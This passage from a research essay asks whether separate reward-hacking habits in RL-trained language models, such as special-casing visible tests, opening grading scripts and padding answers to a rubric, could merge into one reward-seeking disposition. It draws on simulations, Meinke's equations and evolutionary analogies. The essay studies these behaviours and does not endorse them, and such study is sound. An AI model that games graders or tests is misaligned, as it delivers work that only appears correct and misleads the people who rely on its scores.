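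Correlation with reward alone does not account for this compounding. Barzdukas and colleagues note that a different update method, natural gradient ascent, gives the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which each option's share grows at a rate equal to its advantage. Under that method, two equally rewarded options keep the same ratio throughout training. The strength of the compounding in a language model therefore depends on how updates to its parameters change probabilities, which Geodesic lists as an open question.

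Chance can also give one action the lead. Geodesic simulated training runs in which the two better actions started out equally likely and each update was estimated from a small sample of actions. Some runs ended up favouring one action and some the other, depending on which actions were sampled in the first few steps. Larger samples and smaller updates reduced this variation. The same model trained twice on the same tasks might therefore acquire different habits.

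When one strategy has an early lead, it may only delay another that earns more reward. In another simulation, honest work on a task earned an average reward of 0.8, because the model could solve only 80% of the problems, and a hack that always worked earned 1. When both were equally likely at the start, the policy learned the hack. When the hack started out rare enough, the policy learned honest work first but switched to the hack if training continued. So a reward-seeking strategy that earns more than the existing heuristics could eventually overtake them. *Physics of RL* models this competition across many environments.

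The same mathematics applies to motives. Geodesic also simulated a model with two ways of thinking that succeed equally often in training but act differently outside it. The initial split between them determined which came to dominate, and training performance alone could not distinguish the runs. Geodesic cautions that its toy models do not prove language models behave this way.

Barzdukas and colleagues offer some evidence from small language models. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on multiple-choice questions to imitate three policies. Each policy answers questions labelled with years up to its cutoff (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuses later ones. The 2025 policy supplied 15% of the examples and the 2026 policy 5%. Both answer questions labelled 2025 correctly, so reinforcement learning on those questions rewards them equally. After that training, the model followed the 2025 policy 81% of the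 time and the 2026 policy at most 19%, so the ratio between them rose from three to one in the examples to more than four to one. This fits the theory, though the researchers designed the experiment for another purpose and the increase could be larger or smaller in other models.

### Accounting for a change and forecasting it

Calculating the weights in the Price equation requires the probability of each answer before and after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe the equation as a way to account for past changes, not to forecast training. A forecast requires a further assumption about how the weights will depend on the reward.

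Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, assumed that a feature changes in proportion to its covariance with the change in reward, measured across answers to the same question. They altered a reward model in eight ways, giving more or less credit for headers, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. Before training, they sampled answers from six partly trained models, scored them with the original and altered reward models, and recorded their forecasts. They then did 54 training runs, and left out two of the alterations because the answers became extremely long.

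In 20 cases, the forecasts for all six models agreed on the direction in which an alteration would change a feature, and all 20 changes went in that direction. After 200 steps, the forecasts accounted for 82% of the standardised changes in headers, list markers and length. Length is especially relevant to correlated habits because the researchers did not set out to change the credit for it. When a reward model gave more credit for headers, longer answers that contained headers also scored higher. Forecasts based on covariance explained 84% of the change in length, while forecasts based on the direct credit for each feature explained only 7%.

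Wang and colleagues also predicted a broader outcome, how each alteration would affect the gap between the reward and stronger judges' ratings, but these forecasts did not stay accurate for as long. Over steps 20 to 30, the predicted and actual rankings of the alterations had a correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 it was −0.77, so the order had largely reversed. The ranking did not reverse when the researchers replaced the reward model with better ones instead of altering its credit for particular features. In later tests that cut the credit for formatting, the covariance at step 400 had doubled under one training setting and changed sign under another. A habit's current correlation with reward can therefore predict its next changes, but that correlation may change as the model does.

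### Growth without merging

These results support the gradual-assembly claim that training can reinforce fragments separately. Each of the coding model's three habits can strengthen if it correlates with higher reward, even if no answer contains all three. Habits that occur in the same answers can also strengthen one another, because an update that favours one makes those whole answers more likely. Wang and colleagues found that such effects between headers and list markers were small and faded by step 200.

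This does not show that the habits merge. The equation describes the average level of one trait at a time, and all three habits could become nearly universal while separate circuits still produced them. Reasoning about the grader could be a fourth trait with its own covariance, and the equation would describe its growth the same way whether it developed from the other three or had been present in a few answers from the start.

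The language-model experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues don't settle this either. In one, they fine-tuned a model to imitate 20 policies, each of which answered questions with three of six labels and refused the rest. When they then trained it on three of the labels, it came to almost always follow the one policy that answered all three. But the researchers had already taught the model that policy, so it didn't have to build the policy from narrower ones.

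If separate habits did merge into one disposition, a trait score based on the text of the answers might not show it, because the model could go on opening scoring scripts for a new reason. The transmission term could show the change, which would be inside the network. But that term was already large for some features during ordinary training on arithmetic problems, so a large value alone would not be evidence of a merger.

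## Has evolution built complex functions from parts that were useful on their own?

The discovery-first claim resembles an old objection to the theory of evolution. Critics of Charles Darwin argued that natural selection could not have made the eye. Selection spreads a feature only if it helps its bearers survive or reproduce, and an eye seems useless until it has a lens, a retina and a pupil that work together.

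In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection* (1859), Darwin saw no logical impossibility in the eye having developed through a long series of gradations, "each good for its possessor", though he admitted that the idea was enough to stagger anyone. He pointed out that some living animals have much simpler organs, such as a nerve coated with pigment and no lens.

Other critics objected that an eye could keep working as it evolved only if many of its parts changed at once. Darwin answered in a later edition that the changes need not be simultaneous if each is very slight, and that different changes can serve the same purpose. For example, a change in either curvature or density can improve a lens that focuses at the wrong distance.

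This reply works only if the gradations existed and each was useful. Two Swedish biologists later worked out what such a series could look like for the eye.

### From a flat patch to a lens eye

In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve* (1994), Nilsson and Pelger started from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a transparent protective layer above and dark pigment below. They then looked for a sequence of small changes in shape and material that would keep increasing the spatial detail the eye could detect.

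A flat patch of light-sensitive cells can register light and shade but gives little information about the light's direction. If the patch sinks into a hollow, the rim shades some of the cells, so different cells receive light from different directions. Deepening the hollow strengthens this effect until it is about as deep as it is wide. After that, narrowing the opening helps more than deepening the hollow further, as in a pinhole camera, but a narrow opening lets in little light. A lens avoids this problem. It begins as a slightly higher concentration of protein in the transparent material that fills the hollow, which bends the light a little. It improves as the concentration rises and the lens gets closer to the right distance from the receptors.

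Nilsson and Pelger measured the changes in steps of 1%, so doubling a length takes about 70 steps. The whole sequence came to 1,829 steps. To convert these into generations, they used a standard formula for how quickly selection changes a trait:

R = h² × i × V = 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00005

Here R is the proportional change per generation, h² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, i is the intensity of selection, and V is the standard deviation of the trait as a proportion of its average. The trait therefore changes by 0.005% per generation. The number of generations, n, follows from

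1.00005ⁿ = 1.01¹⁸²⁹

which gives about 364,000. For a small animal that reproduces once a year, that is a few hundred thousand years. The estimate is pessimistic because Nilsson and Pelger chose low values for selection and variation, and made the changes one after another although several could happen at once.

The calculation begins with cells that already respond to light, and it assumes that selection always favours finer spatial detail and that suitable variation never runs out. *The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that it is a theoretical model, although people sometimes call it a simulation. No simulated animals competed, so it did not test whether selection would follow this path. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* supports the estimate but notes that it covers only the geometry of an isolated eye. A sharper image is of no use to an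 animal whose nervous system can't process the extra detail. Nilsson and Pelger did show that at least one continuous path leads to a lens eye without any drop in optical performance along the way.

### An experiment with digital organisms

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues tested stepwise assembly directly, using a software platform called Avida. Its digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for the energy they need to run. Each population had room for 3,600 organisms and started with identical copies of an ancestor that could copy itself but do nothing else. The ancestor's genome was a loop of 50 instructions. Copying errors sometimes changed, deleted or inserted an instruction.

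An organism gained energy by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits, which let it run faster and so reproduce faster. Each function multiplied its energy supply by a fixed factor, from 2 for the two easiest functions to 32 for the hardest. The hardest, EQU (for "equals"), outputs a 1 wherever two strings have the same digit and a 0 everywhere else. The only logic instruction available was "nand", which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 1. EQU takes at least five nand operations, plus instructions to read, move and output the strings. The shortest program the researchers could write for EQU had 19 instructions.

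When all nine functions earned energy, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. The researchers then stopped rewarding one or two of the simpler functions, testing all 36 possible combinations with ten populations each. Of these 360 populations, 124 (34%) evolved EQU, including at least one for every combination, so no particular simpler function was necessary. When only EQU earned energy, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though they tried more genomes on average (about 21.5 million each, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned energy). Without rewards for simpler functions, selection had no intermediate steps toward EQU to preserve.

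Avida records every ancestor, so the researchers could trace how one population evolved EQU. The function first appeared 111 genetic steps from the original ancestor. Of those steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. It needed 35 of them for EQU, and 22 of those 35 were also needed for simpler functions.

Most of the harmful steps reduced fitness by less than 3%, but step 110 destroyed a simple function called NAND and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms had this genome, but the very next mutation in their line produced EQU. When the researchers reversed step 110 in the new organism, EQU disappeared, so this solution depended on the harmful mutation. The mutation that produced EQU also destroyed another function, AND. Losing NAND and AND divided the energy supply by 2 × 4 = 8, while EQU multiplied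 it by 32, so the two steps together increased it fourfold.

Detours of this kind were uncommon. The step just before EQU was harmful in five of the 23 populations, and EQU depended on it in three of those. At the last step, 20 of the 23 mutations that completed EQU destroyed at least one simpler function, and 20 would have reduced fitness if EQU had earned no energy. But such losses need not be permanent. In the population that the researchers traced, the most common organism at the end of the experiment performed all nine functions. EQU had used parts of the simpler functions without permanently replacing them, and each of them still earned energy.

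Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by studying a function that could be built on simpler, useful ones. They replied that evolutionary theory requires such simpler functions, and that EQU never evolved when they went unrewarded. The reply is a sound defence of the theory, but it leaves open how often an environment rewards the simpler functions, since the researchers had set the rewards to double with each increase in difficulty. Even when all the simpler functions were rewarded, 27 of 50 populations did not evolve EQU during the experiment.

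### Parts that change their use

In Avida, organisms gained energy for performing the simpler functions as well as EQU. In nature, the early stages of an organ may have helped in a different way from the finished organ. This is the usual answer to an objection the biologist St George Mivart raised in 1871, that the beginnings of a useful structure could not work as the perfected form does. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, put the objection as the question of what good 5% of a wing is.

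Gould and Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for a feature that helps its bearers now but that selection did not build for its current role. The feature may have evolved for another role or been a by-product with no role. For example, the gaps between the bones of a newborn mammal's skull make birth easier. But Darwin noted that young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, also have these gaps. He concluded that the gaps came from the way skulls grow and that mammals later benefited from them.

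Gould and Vrba discuss a sequence that other researchers had proposed for the evolution of feathers. In this sequence, feathers first kept a running dinosaur warm, larger feathers on its arms then helped it catch insects, and feathered arms later made flight possible. The black heron also uses its wings to shade shallow water so that it can see fish. Gould and Vrba did not vouch for the proposed sequence, but they said that finding a small, feathered running dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle part of it. Since the 1990s, palaeontologists have found several feathered dinosaurs that could not fly, though these are relatives of birds and not necessarily their ancestors.

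A part will probably not suit a new use perfectly at first, so selection then modifies it. Gould and Vrba call these changes secondary adaptations. The part can also keep its old use. Feathers still keep birds warm. Bone may have begun as a store of phosphate, and it still stores phosphate while supporting the body. Gene duplication makes this easier, because one copy can keep its old function while the other changes. Lysozyme is an enzyme that kills bacteria, and a modified duplicate of its gene now helps mammals make the sugar in milk.

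Exaptation also makes it risky to infer a feature's history from its present use. Someone who knew only modern birds might conclude that feathers first evolved for flight.

### Bacteria that learned to eat citrate

Researchers have watched one such change of use happen in the laboratory. In 1988, Richard Lenski's group started 12 nearly identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in a liquid with a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about 12 times as much citrate. *E. coli* can digest citrate but cannot bring it into the cell when oxygen is present. Every day the group transfers 1% of each population to fresh liquid, and every 500 generations it freezes a sample.

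By generation 31,500, some bacteria in one of 12 *E. coli* populations could grow weakly on citrate. Shortly after generation 33,000, their descendants grew on it so well that the population became several times larger. None of the other 11 had acquired the ability after 70,000 generations, according to *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli in a novel citrate-only resource environment* (2020).

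Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, tested whether the ability required a single, extremely rare mutation or depended on earlier mutations that only this population had accumulated. He used the frozen samples to rerun evolution from different points. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestral strain, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Reruns from 270 starting points yielded 17 citrate-using mutants, all from bacteria of generation 20,000 or later.

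*Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012) identified the mutation that first gave the bacteria a detectable ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. *E. coli* already has a gene, citT, for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally inactive when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put one copy of citT under the control of a different promoter, a DNA sequence that turns on neighbouring genes. This promoter works in oxygen, so the bacteria could make the existing transporter under conditions where they previously hadn't.

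The first version was barely useful. When the researchers put a single copy of the new arrangement into a related strain, the bacteria took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to begin growing on citrate. In the main experiment, they would have been moved to fresh liquid long before then. They still had a 1% advantage over bacteria without the arrangement. Extra copies later made growth on citrate much faster. Blount and colleagues call the three stages potentiation (earlier mutations bring the ability within reach), actualization (it appears) and refinement (it becomes effective).

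To test for potentiation, they put many copies of the arrangement into the ancestor and three evolved strains. Only the strain from the branch that had produced the citrate users grew well and consistently on citrate. The other three grew slowly and erratically, so the same arrangement worked much better alongside some earlier mutations than others.

Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) complicated this account in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. Activating citT in the ancestor gave it an advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest their test could detect. Activating it was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from later in the population's history, and reduced fitness by more than 20% in five of those. They concluded that the mutation that activates citT, the first step towards citrate use, was slightly useful from the beginning but couldn't spread because mutations that improved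 growth on glucose were more useful. Some of the population then adapted in ways that made the citT mutation harmful. It succeeded only in a line where it was beneficial again, and after competition from other improvements had slowed.

Researchers still disagree about how much the result depended on this history. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) question the impression given by the long wait for citrate use. Their laboratory had obtained citrate users much sooner by selecting directly for growth on citrate. That result is compatible with the findings of Leon and colleagues, since a weak ability to eat citrate helps bacteria far more when they have little else to eat.

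### When stepwise assembly works

These cases suggest three conditions for building a complex function in steps:

1. The intermediate stages pay, and pay better than the alternatives available at the time. Activating citT in the ancestral bacteria met the first part of this condition but not the second. A population can get past an occasional harmful step, as in Avida, but nobody should count on a long series of them.
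2. The parts can be reused. EQU drew on instructions that already served simpler functions, and the citrate eaters on a transporter that already worked without oxygen.
3. Combining the parts pays more than keeping them apart. In the lineage that the Avida researchers traced, the mutation that completed EQU also destroyed AND, which was worth a factor of 4. If EQU had been worth only a factor of 2, the same mutation would have reduced the organism's energy.

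The third condition is the easiest to overlook, because functions can share parts and remain separate when each is still useful on its own. Animal drives such as hunger and lust have also stayed separate.

The coding model with three habits meets the first condition only in part. Fitting visible tests, opening the scoring script and padding explanations can each raise the score on some tasks, but an unreliable judgement about what the grader rewards can lower it, and even a useful one may lose out to a habit that is already common. Reuse is plausible, because the model could use sample outputs in a scoring script to fit the tests, and could learn from a rubric in the same folder which topics to mention. Whether combining the habits raises the score depends on the tasks. If visible tests always determine the score for code and one fixed rubric always determines the score for explanations,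 the separate habits already score as well as a general policy would. If the basis for scoring varies between tasks and the model can find it out, a single judgement about the grader could score higher. Harmful steps would probably be harder to get past than they were in Avida, where two organisms could carry a harmful mutation while thousands of others went on without it. A training run usually updates only one set of parameters, with no others training alongside it.

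## What would make separate heuristics merge into one disposition?

The coding model's three habits all involve working out what the grader checks for. To fit the visible tests, the model has to find out which outputs they expect. Opening files with "test" or "grade" in their names can show it how the grader works, and useful padding depends on a good guess about what the rubric lists. The main argument for merging is that training strengthens this shared part on every task where any of the habits increases reward, but strengthens the rest of each habit only on that habit's own tasks.

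### A shared sub-task

The argument has five steps:

1. Training reinforces the habits separately, because each goes with higher reward on some tasks.
2. Parts of the network that help to work out what the grader checks contribute to more than one habit. For example, a feature that responds to statements of requirements could be active when the model reads a test file and also when it reads a rubric.
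3. Those parts gain from updates on all of these tasks, so they become more accurate than any one habit would have made them.
4. As their accuracy improves, acting on their output earns more reward. Updates then strengthen the connections from them to particular actions, such as adding a special case to the code or a paragraph about security to the explanation.
5. On an unfamiliar kind of task, the model has no local habit yet, but the shared parts already supply a usable guess about the scoring. Updates there reinforce acting on that guess.

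After the fifth step, one judgement about what the grader rewards would control all three actions, and the model would be reward-seeking. It would not be reward-seeking after the third step, because a model could have a single, excellent circuit for reading scoring scripts and use it only to find sample outputs.

The second step is an assumption. Fitting the tests might consist of copying any value that follows the word "expected", and padding might consist of adding a fixed list of topics. The two habits would then have nothing in common for training to strengthen. Pretraining makes some overlap more likely, because it gives a language model a general concept of assessment.

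The size of the effect depends on how many training environments there are, where an environment is a family of tasks with its own way of scoring, and on how much learning carries over between them. Suppose that training gives each of M environments one update per round, and that a fraction k of each update carries over to the shared part's performance in every other environment. In any one environment, the shared part then improves at a rate proportional to

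1 + (M − 1)k

while a part that is specific to that environment improves at a rate of 1. If k is 0.1, the shared part's rate is 1 with a single environment, 2 with 11 environments and 11 with 101. If k is 0, extra environments make no difference.

Any general skill gets the same advantage. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably generalises well across environments. Working out what the user wants is also a general skill, and on most tasks it leads to the same answer as working out what the grader checks. The shared-component argument therefore supports reward-seeking over that skill only if there are enough tasks where the two answers differ and the one based on the grader's checks earns more reward.

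### Meinke's two branches

Alex Meinke of Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception and related risks in AI systems, developed a mathematical version of this competition in *Physics of RL*. He divides a language model's attempts into two branches, those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The expected reward in environment i is

Rᵢ = pᵢSᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)Lᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that an attempt is reward-seeking. The reward-seeking skill Sᵢ is the average reward of reward-seeking attempts, and the local skill Lᵢ is the average reward of all other attempts. The local branch contains the heuristics, which may work well in one environment and be useless in the next. The skill gap is Sᵢ − Lᵢ.

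All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, so Meinke expresses each through a sigmoid function, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), with p = σ(z), S = σ(x) and L = σ(y). If training moves z, x and y in the directions that raise expected reward, then in a single environment

dz/dt = α p(1 − p)(S − L)

dx/dt = β p S(1 − S)

dy/dt = λ (1 − p) L(1 − L)

The constants α, β and λ, which Meinke calls learnabilities, set how quickly each quantity responds to training. In the first equation, reasoning about reward becomes more common while it earns more than the heuristics and less common while it earns less. This equation has the same form as the rule in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, so a strategy the model rarely uses grows slowly. In the other two equations, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking, the heuristics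 get 99 times as much practice.

Both skills can eventually reach 1, so the outcome depends on which branch takes over before the other catches up.

Meinke found that reward-seeking can win out over heuristics in a single environment in two ways. It can start with higher skill, provided the heuristics don't close the gap too quickly, or it can start with equal skill and improve fast enough to pull ahead despite getting less practice. A commenter suggested that it might improve quickly because explicit reasoning about reward could lead a model to try effective strategies and to apply what it learns in one context to another. The commenter thought the opposite was also plausible, because a model with a drive specific to one context might more readily think of the best strategy for that context.

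### Why more environments help the general strategy

With M identical environments, the equations keep the same form, but each learnability grows by its own factor of 1 + (M − 1)k, where k measures how well learning carries over between environments. Reasoning about reward, skill at that reasoning, and local skill can each have a different k. Meinke focuses on the case where reward-seeking reasoning carries over well and local skill barely does. Adding environments then makes reward-seeking spread faster, but doesn't make the competing heuristics improve faster.

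An approximation shows how many environments this might take. While reward-seeking is rare, its probability changes at a rate of about

dp/dt ≈ m p²(S − L), where m = α(1 + (M − 1)k)

One factor of p is there because the model seldom produces such attempts, and the other because a change in z has little effect on a probability near zero. If p₀ is the starting probability, the solution is

1/p₀ − 1/p ≈ mA

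where A is the skill gap added up over training. Reward-seeking becomes common if mA approaches 1/p₀ before the heuristics close the gap.

Suppose α is 1, k is 0.1, and the heuristics close the gap after A has reached 2. If 1% of attempts are reward-seeking at the start, m has to be about 50, which takes 491 environments. If only 0.1% are, m has to be about 500, which takes 4,991 environments, or about ten times as many.

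This agrees with the main result of *Physics of RL*. Meinke defines the critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. When he plotted the critical diversity against the starting probability of reward-seeking on a log-log plot, the result was close to a straight line. In these equations, then, enough diversity lets reward-seeking win from any starting probability above zero.

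Meinke also simulated environments that differ from one another. He placed them at random points in a space, made transfer weaker with distance, and varied the starting skills and learnabilities. He found a similar relationship between critical diversity and starting probability with up to 10,000 environments and three ways of arranging the points. The numbers of environments mean little, because he rescaled the distances so that the three arrangements agreed at one starting probability. We can't tell from the simulations whether a real training run, with its mixture of coding, mathematics and conversation, is above or below the threshold.

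The result also depends heavily on the assumption about transfer. If all three quantities carried over equally well, adding identical environments would produce the same outcome faster. Some heuristics probably carry over well. For instance, a habit of running code before submitting it would help in almost any programming environment. The simulations of varied environments therefore assume that reward-seeking has an advantage in skill on average and transfers no worse than the heuristics.

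### More variety on the same budget

Meinke trains on all environments in parallel until the system settles, so adding environments also adds training. Developers usually have limited computing power and must divide it among environments.

Variety can still favour a general strategy when the total number of updates is fixed. Suppose developers can run 1,010 updates and k is again 0.1. If they run them all in one environment, the shared part and the habit specific to that environment both get 1,010 updates' worth of training. If they divide the updates equally among 101 environments, each local habit gets 10 updates' worth. In each environment, the shared part gets the same 10 plus a tenth of the 1,000 updates run elsewhere, for a total of 110.

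The shared part has therefore had far less effective training than it would have had in a single environment, but it has now had 11 times as much as the local habits. Spreading a fixed amount of training across more environments slows all the learning, and it slows the local habits most. In Meinke's terms, the heuristics stay weak for longer, so the skill gap persists.

This also limits how much variety can help. As the number of environments grows, the training that reaches the shared part in each of them falls towards a tenth of the budget, or 101 updates' worth. If reward-seeking starts out too rare to take off with that much training, adding more environments won't change that. Developers remove this limit if they increase the length of training along with the variety, as laboratories tend to do from one model to the next.

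To test this arithmetic on a real training run, we would need to measure what makes a trait spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework is meant to replace qualitative arguments about these pressures with quantities that people can compare and test. The researchers checked it on several training pipelines.

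### When one mechanism can serve every environment

The argument so far assumes that a change that helps in one environment also helps, or at least does no harm, in the others. The essay *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* considers what happens when environments conflict and developers alternate between them. It proposes that the result depends on how easily the model can tell the environments apart and how much pressure there is to share circuits.

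If the same structure helps in every environment, the essay predicts that training will produce an "ecological generalist", one mechanism that works in all of them. If the environments have conflicting requirements but the model can easily recognise which one it is in, it learns a "conditional policy", a set of specialists with a thin layer that switches between them. If the requirements conflict and the model can't tell the environments apart, each phase of training partly overwrites the last, which the essay calls "strategy churn". The essay predicts that real systems will contain a mixture of all three.

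A commenter doubted that training would often produce the layer that switches between specialized heuristics. If a model trains in one environment and then moves permanently to another, it never has to choose between them, because the most recently learned heuristic is always the right one. The ability to switch would increase reward only if training alternated repeatedly between environments or mixed them.

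The habit of fitting the visible tests creates a conflict of this kind, because it raises reward where those tests decide the score and lowers it where hidden tests do. Training on both kinds of task therefore favours learning when to use the habit. A model might recognise incidental features of each environment, such as the folder layout, and would then have a conditional policy made of separate habits. Or it might infer from any available evidence which tests count, which would be reward-seeking, at least within programming. The pressure to switch correctly could produce either solution. Training on many environments whose incidental features don't reveal how the grader works favours the second.

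Removing a model's ability to recognise environments could broaden a heuristic without turning it into reward-seeking. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, observes that models which seek high scores tend to satisfy automated graders to the letter, but that this tendency seems partly confined to settings where the model believes an automated grader is present. Some developers might consider removing general knowledge about graders from a model's training data to reduce score-seeking. One possibility Puria describes is that the literal-minded behaviour would still earn reward, but the model could no longer connect it so closely with automated graders, so it might spread to work that people judge. Puria doesn't think this is the most likely result. Even if it happened, the model wouldn't have become reward-seeking, because it would be representing its graders less than before.

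How the prompt presents a rewarded habit may also affect what the habit merges with. Some developers use inoculation prompting, where they ask for the unwanted behaviour during training, for example by telling the model to write code that works only on the provided tests. The *Optimisation* essay argues that special-casing the tests then no longer conflicts with being helpful, so the model can use its existing instruction-following circuits and need not develop a separate personality for such tasks. Puria warns that the method might instead reinforce reward-seeking and merely tie it to other features of those environments. The two accounts differ over which disposition the update strengthens when the model earns the same reward for the same code.

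### Why the result might not be reward-seeking

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, proposes a more general account of this kind of competition. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation in an AI system that influences what the system does, sometimes only in certain contexts. Turner's heuristic of grabbing any trash in the centre of view is one example. A pattern's influence is how different the system's actions would be without it (definition quoted in Betley, 2026, *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*). A pattern tends to gain influence when it leads to rewarded actions and lose it when it leads to penalised ones.

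Meinke's equations describe a special case with two patterns. Puria summarises the same idea for a model with several motivations it might act on in a given domain. When a behaviour is highly rewarded, the model becomes more skilful at it, and the motivation behind it grows stronger at the expense of the others. Both effects extend to similar domains. A commenter on *Physics of RL* praised it for expressing the basic dynamics of the behavioural selection model mathematically and for adding the idea of learnability. Previously, the commenter would have said only that some kinds of reward-seeking use the best strategies and that training selects those.

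Redwood Research points out that this reasoning favours several goals closely related to a pattern's success in training, of which seeking reward is only one, and calls them all fitness-seeking. A model might aim for a high score, but it might equally aim to have its current behaviour reinforced, or to be the version that developers deploy. Each goal applies in every environment and leads to nearly the same actions during training, so each could benefit from transfer in the way Meinke describes. He says something similar about seeking power as a means to other ends.

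The three coding habits could therefore merge into something other than the goal of getting reward, such as a general aim of making every visible check pass, whether in a test suite, a style checker or a rubric. During training, a model with this aim would look much like a reward-seeking model. But if it learned that a hidden review decided the score, it would keep working on the visible checks, whereas a reward-seeking model would switch to the review. A model that wanted to be deployed would also switch to the review if it believed that deployment depended on its score, so it would count as reward-seeking too.

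Meinke's single probability p covers many of these possibilities. He explained in the comments that he wasn't trying to specify how a model conceives of reward. It might think about what the grader wants, what will change its parameters, or a number stored in memory. Another commenter argued that he had conflated whether the system plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can affect. In one of the commenter's examples, a system without foresight interferes slightly with its own reward by accident. Training reinforces the interference, which becomes more frequent and more general until the system reliably sets its reward very high. A broad disposition that raises reward could develop gradually this way without the system needing to represent a grader.

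### Amplification and assembly

Meinke's equations describe the amplification of reward-seeking but not its assembly, because they start with a reward-seeking branch that already has a small probability, p. If p were exactly zero, its rate of change would also be zero, and adding environments would not raise it. Similarly, in the table experiment by Soubki and colleagues, a trait could not spread if no answer displayed it. The equations also treat the branch as a single quantity, with no parts that could merge. Someone who holds the discovery-first view could accept the whole analysis as showing how far a reward-seeking thought can spread once it has occurred.

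The equations also assume that what a model learns by using heuristics doesn't improve its performance when it reasons about reward. Meinke calls this assumption "probably pretty unrealistic". A model that has correctly inferred that only the visible tests count still has to write code that passes them, and it can use the skills it has already learned.

In a footnote, Meinke suggests an improved version in which the reward-seeking branch earns more as the model learns local heuristics, but the heuristics gain nothing from reward-seeking. One way to write this is

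Sᵢ = σ(xᵢ + b yᵢ)

where b runs from 0 (no coupling) to 1 (full coupling). Suppose heuristics succeed 50% of the time at first and reward-seeking 80%. Training then raises the heuristics' success rate to 80%. Without coupling, and with no learning of its own, reward-seeking has lost its advantage. If b is 0.5, its success rate has risen to 89%, and if b is 1, to 94%. The heuristics' progress no longer closes the gap completely, and Meinke notes that reward-seeking would win more easily in such a system.

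A commenter objected that skills take training, so if reward-seeking does well mainly because it draws on local skill, the model may gain more from improving that skill further than from learning to reason about graders. But if reward-seeking generalises and local skill doesn't, reward-seeking needs less training to reach the same performance, and the commenter expected training to converge on it however rare it was at the start. Which case applies probably depends on how much of the work differs between environments. For example, reading a new scoring script is a small part of writing a compiler but a large part of filling in a form to match an unfamiliar checklist.

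The coupling in the footnote lets reward-seeking use the skills that heuristics have built up, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to reason about reward in the first place. A model of assembly would need a second coupling, from the heuristics to p. One simple possibility is to divide reward-seeking into the three things it requires: representing the grader, inferring what it rewards, and choosing an action on that basis. If these occur independently with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, then

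p = q₁q₂q₃

Suppose each has a probability of 10% at the start, so all three occur together in 0.1% of attempts. Training then strengthens each one for separate reasons until each reaches 50%. All three now occur together in 12.5% of attempts, 125 times as often as before, even if no update has reinforced a complete reward-seeking attempt. With the numbers used earlier (k = 0.1 and A = 2), amplification from that point would take a few dozen environments instead of about 5,000.

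Gradual assembly would add an earlier step to Meinke's account, in which the heuristics raise the starting probability before selection across varied environments increases it further. However, the calculation makes some generous assumptions. The three parts might not occur independently, and a model that represents graders mostly in coding tasks and follows explicit criteria mostly in writing tasks would seldom combine them. Each part also has to increase reward by itself. The first two probably can, since inferring what a text requires is useful in almost every task. Choosing an action based on that inference is harder to explain, because it has no obvious use without the other two parts, unless the model has already learned something similar, such as adapting its answers to a user's preferences.

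Meinke proposes testing his equations on small language models. Researchers would build environments in which reasoning about reward gives a measurable advantage, fine-tune a model to reason that way often enough for training to reinforce it, and then train the model in one or more of those environments. They could measure how well its skills and reasoning carry over to other environments, and whether training in more varied environments reduces the amount of fine-tuning needed for reward-seeking to prevail. These experiments would test whether training amplifies reasoning about reward, but not how that reasoning first arises, because the fine-tuning would supply it. To test whether separate heuristics can combine into reward-seeking, researchers could skip that fine-tuning. They could train a model to find scoring files in one set of environments and to follow stated criteria in another,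 then check whether, in a third set, it uses a scoring file to choose its actions more often than models given only one kind of training.

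## What could keep the heuristics separate?

A model can keep its special-purpose habits indefinitely if merging them would earn nothing extra, or if the extra reward wouldn't cover the cost.

### Habits that already earn full reward

Once the coding model's habits pass a task every time, every answer to it earns the same reward. The GRPO advantage, (Rᵢ − μ)/σ, is then 0/0, which standard implementations set to 0. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes nothing to the update. The only term that can remain is an optional KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting from a reference version of itself. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) confirmed this on 190 mathematics problems that a model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts.

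The signal fades before it disappears. If each answer passes independently with probability p, a group of G answers contains both passes and failures with probability

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

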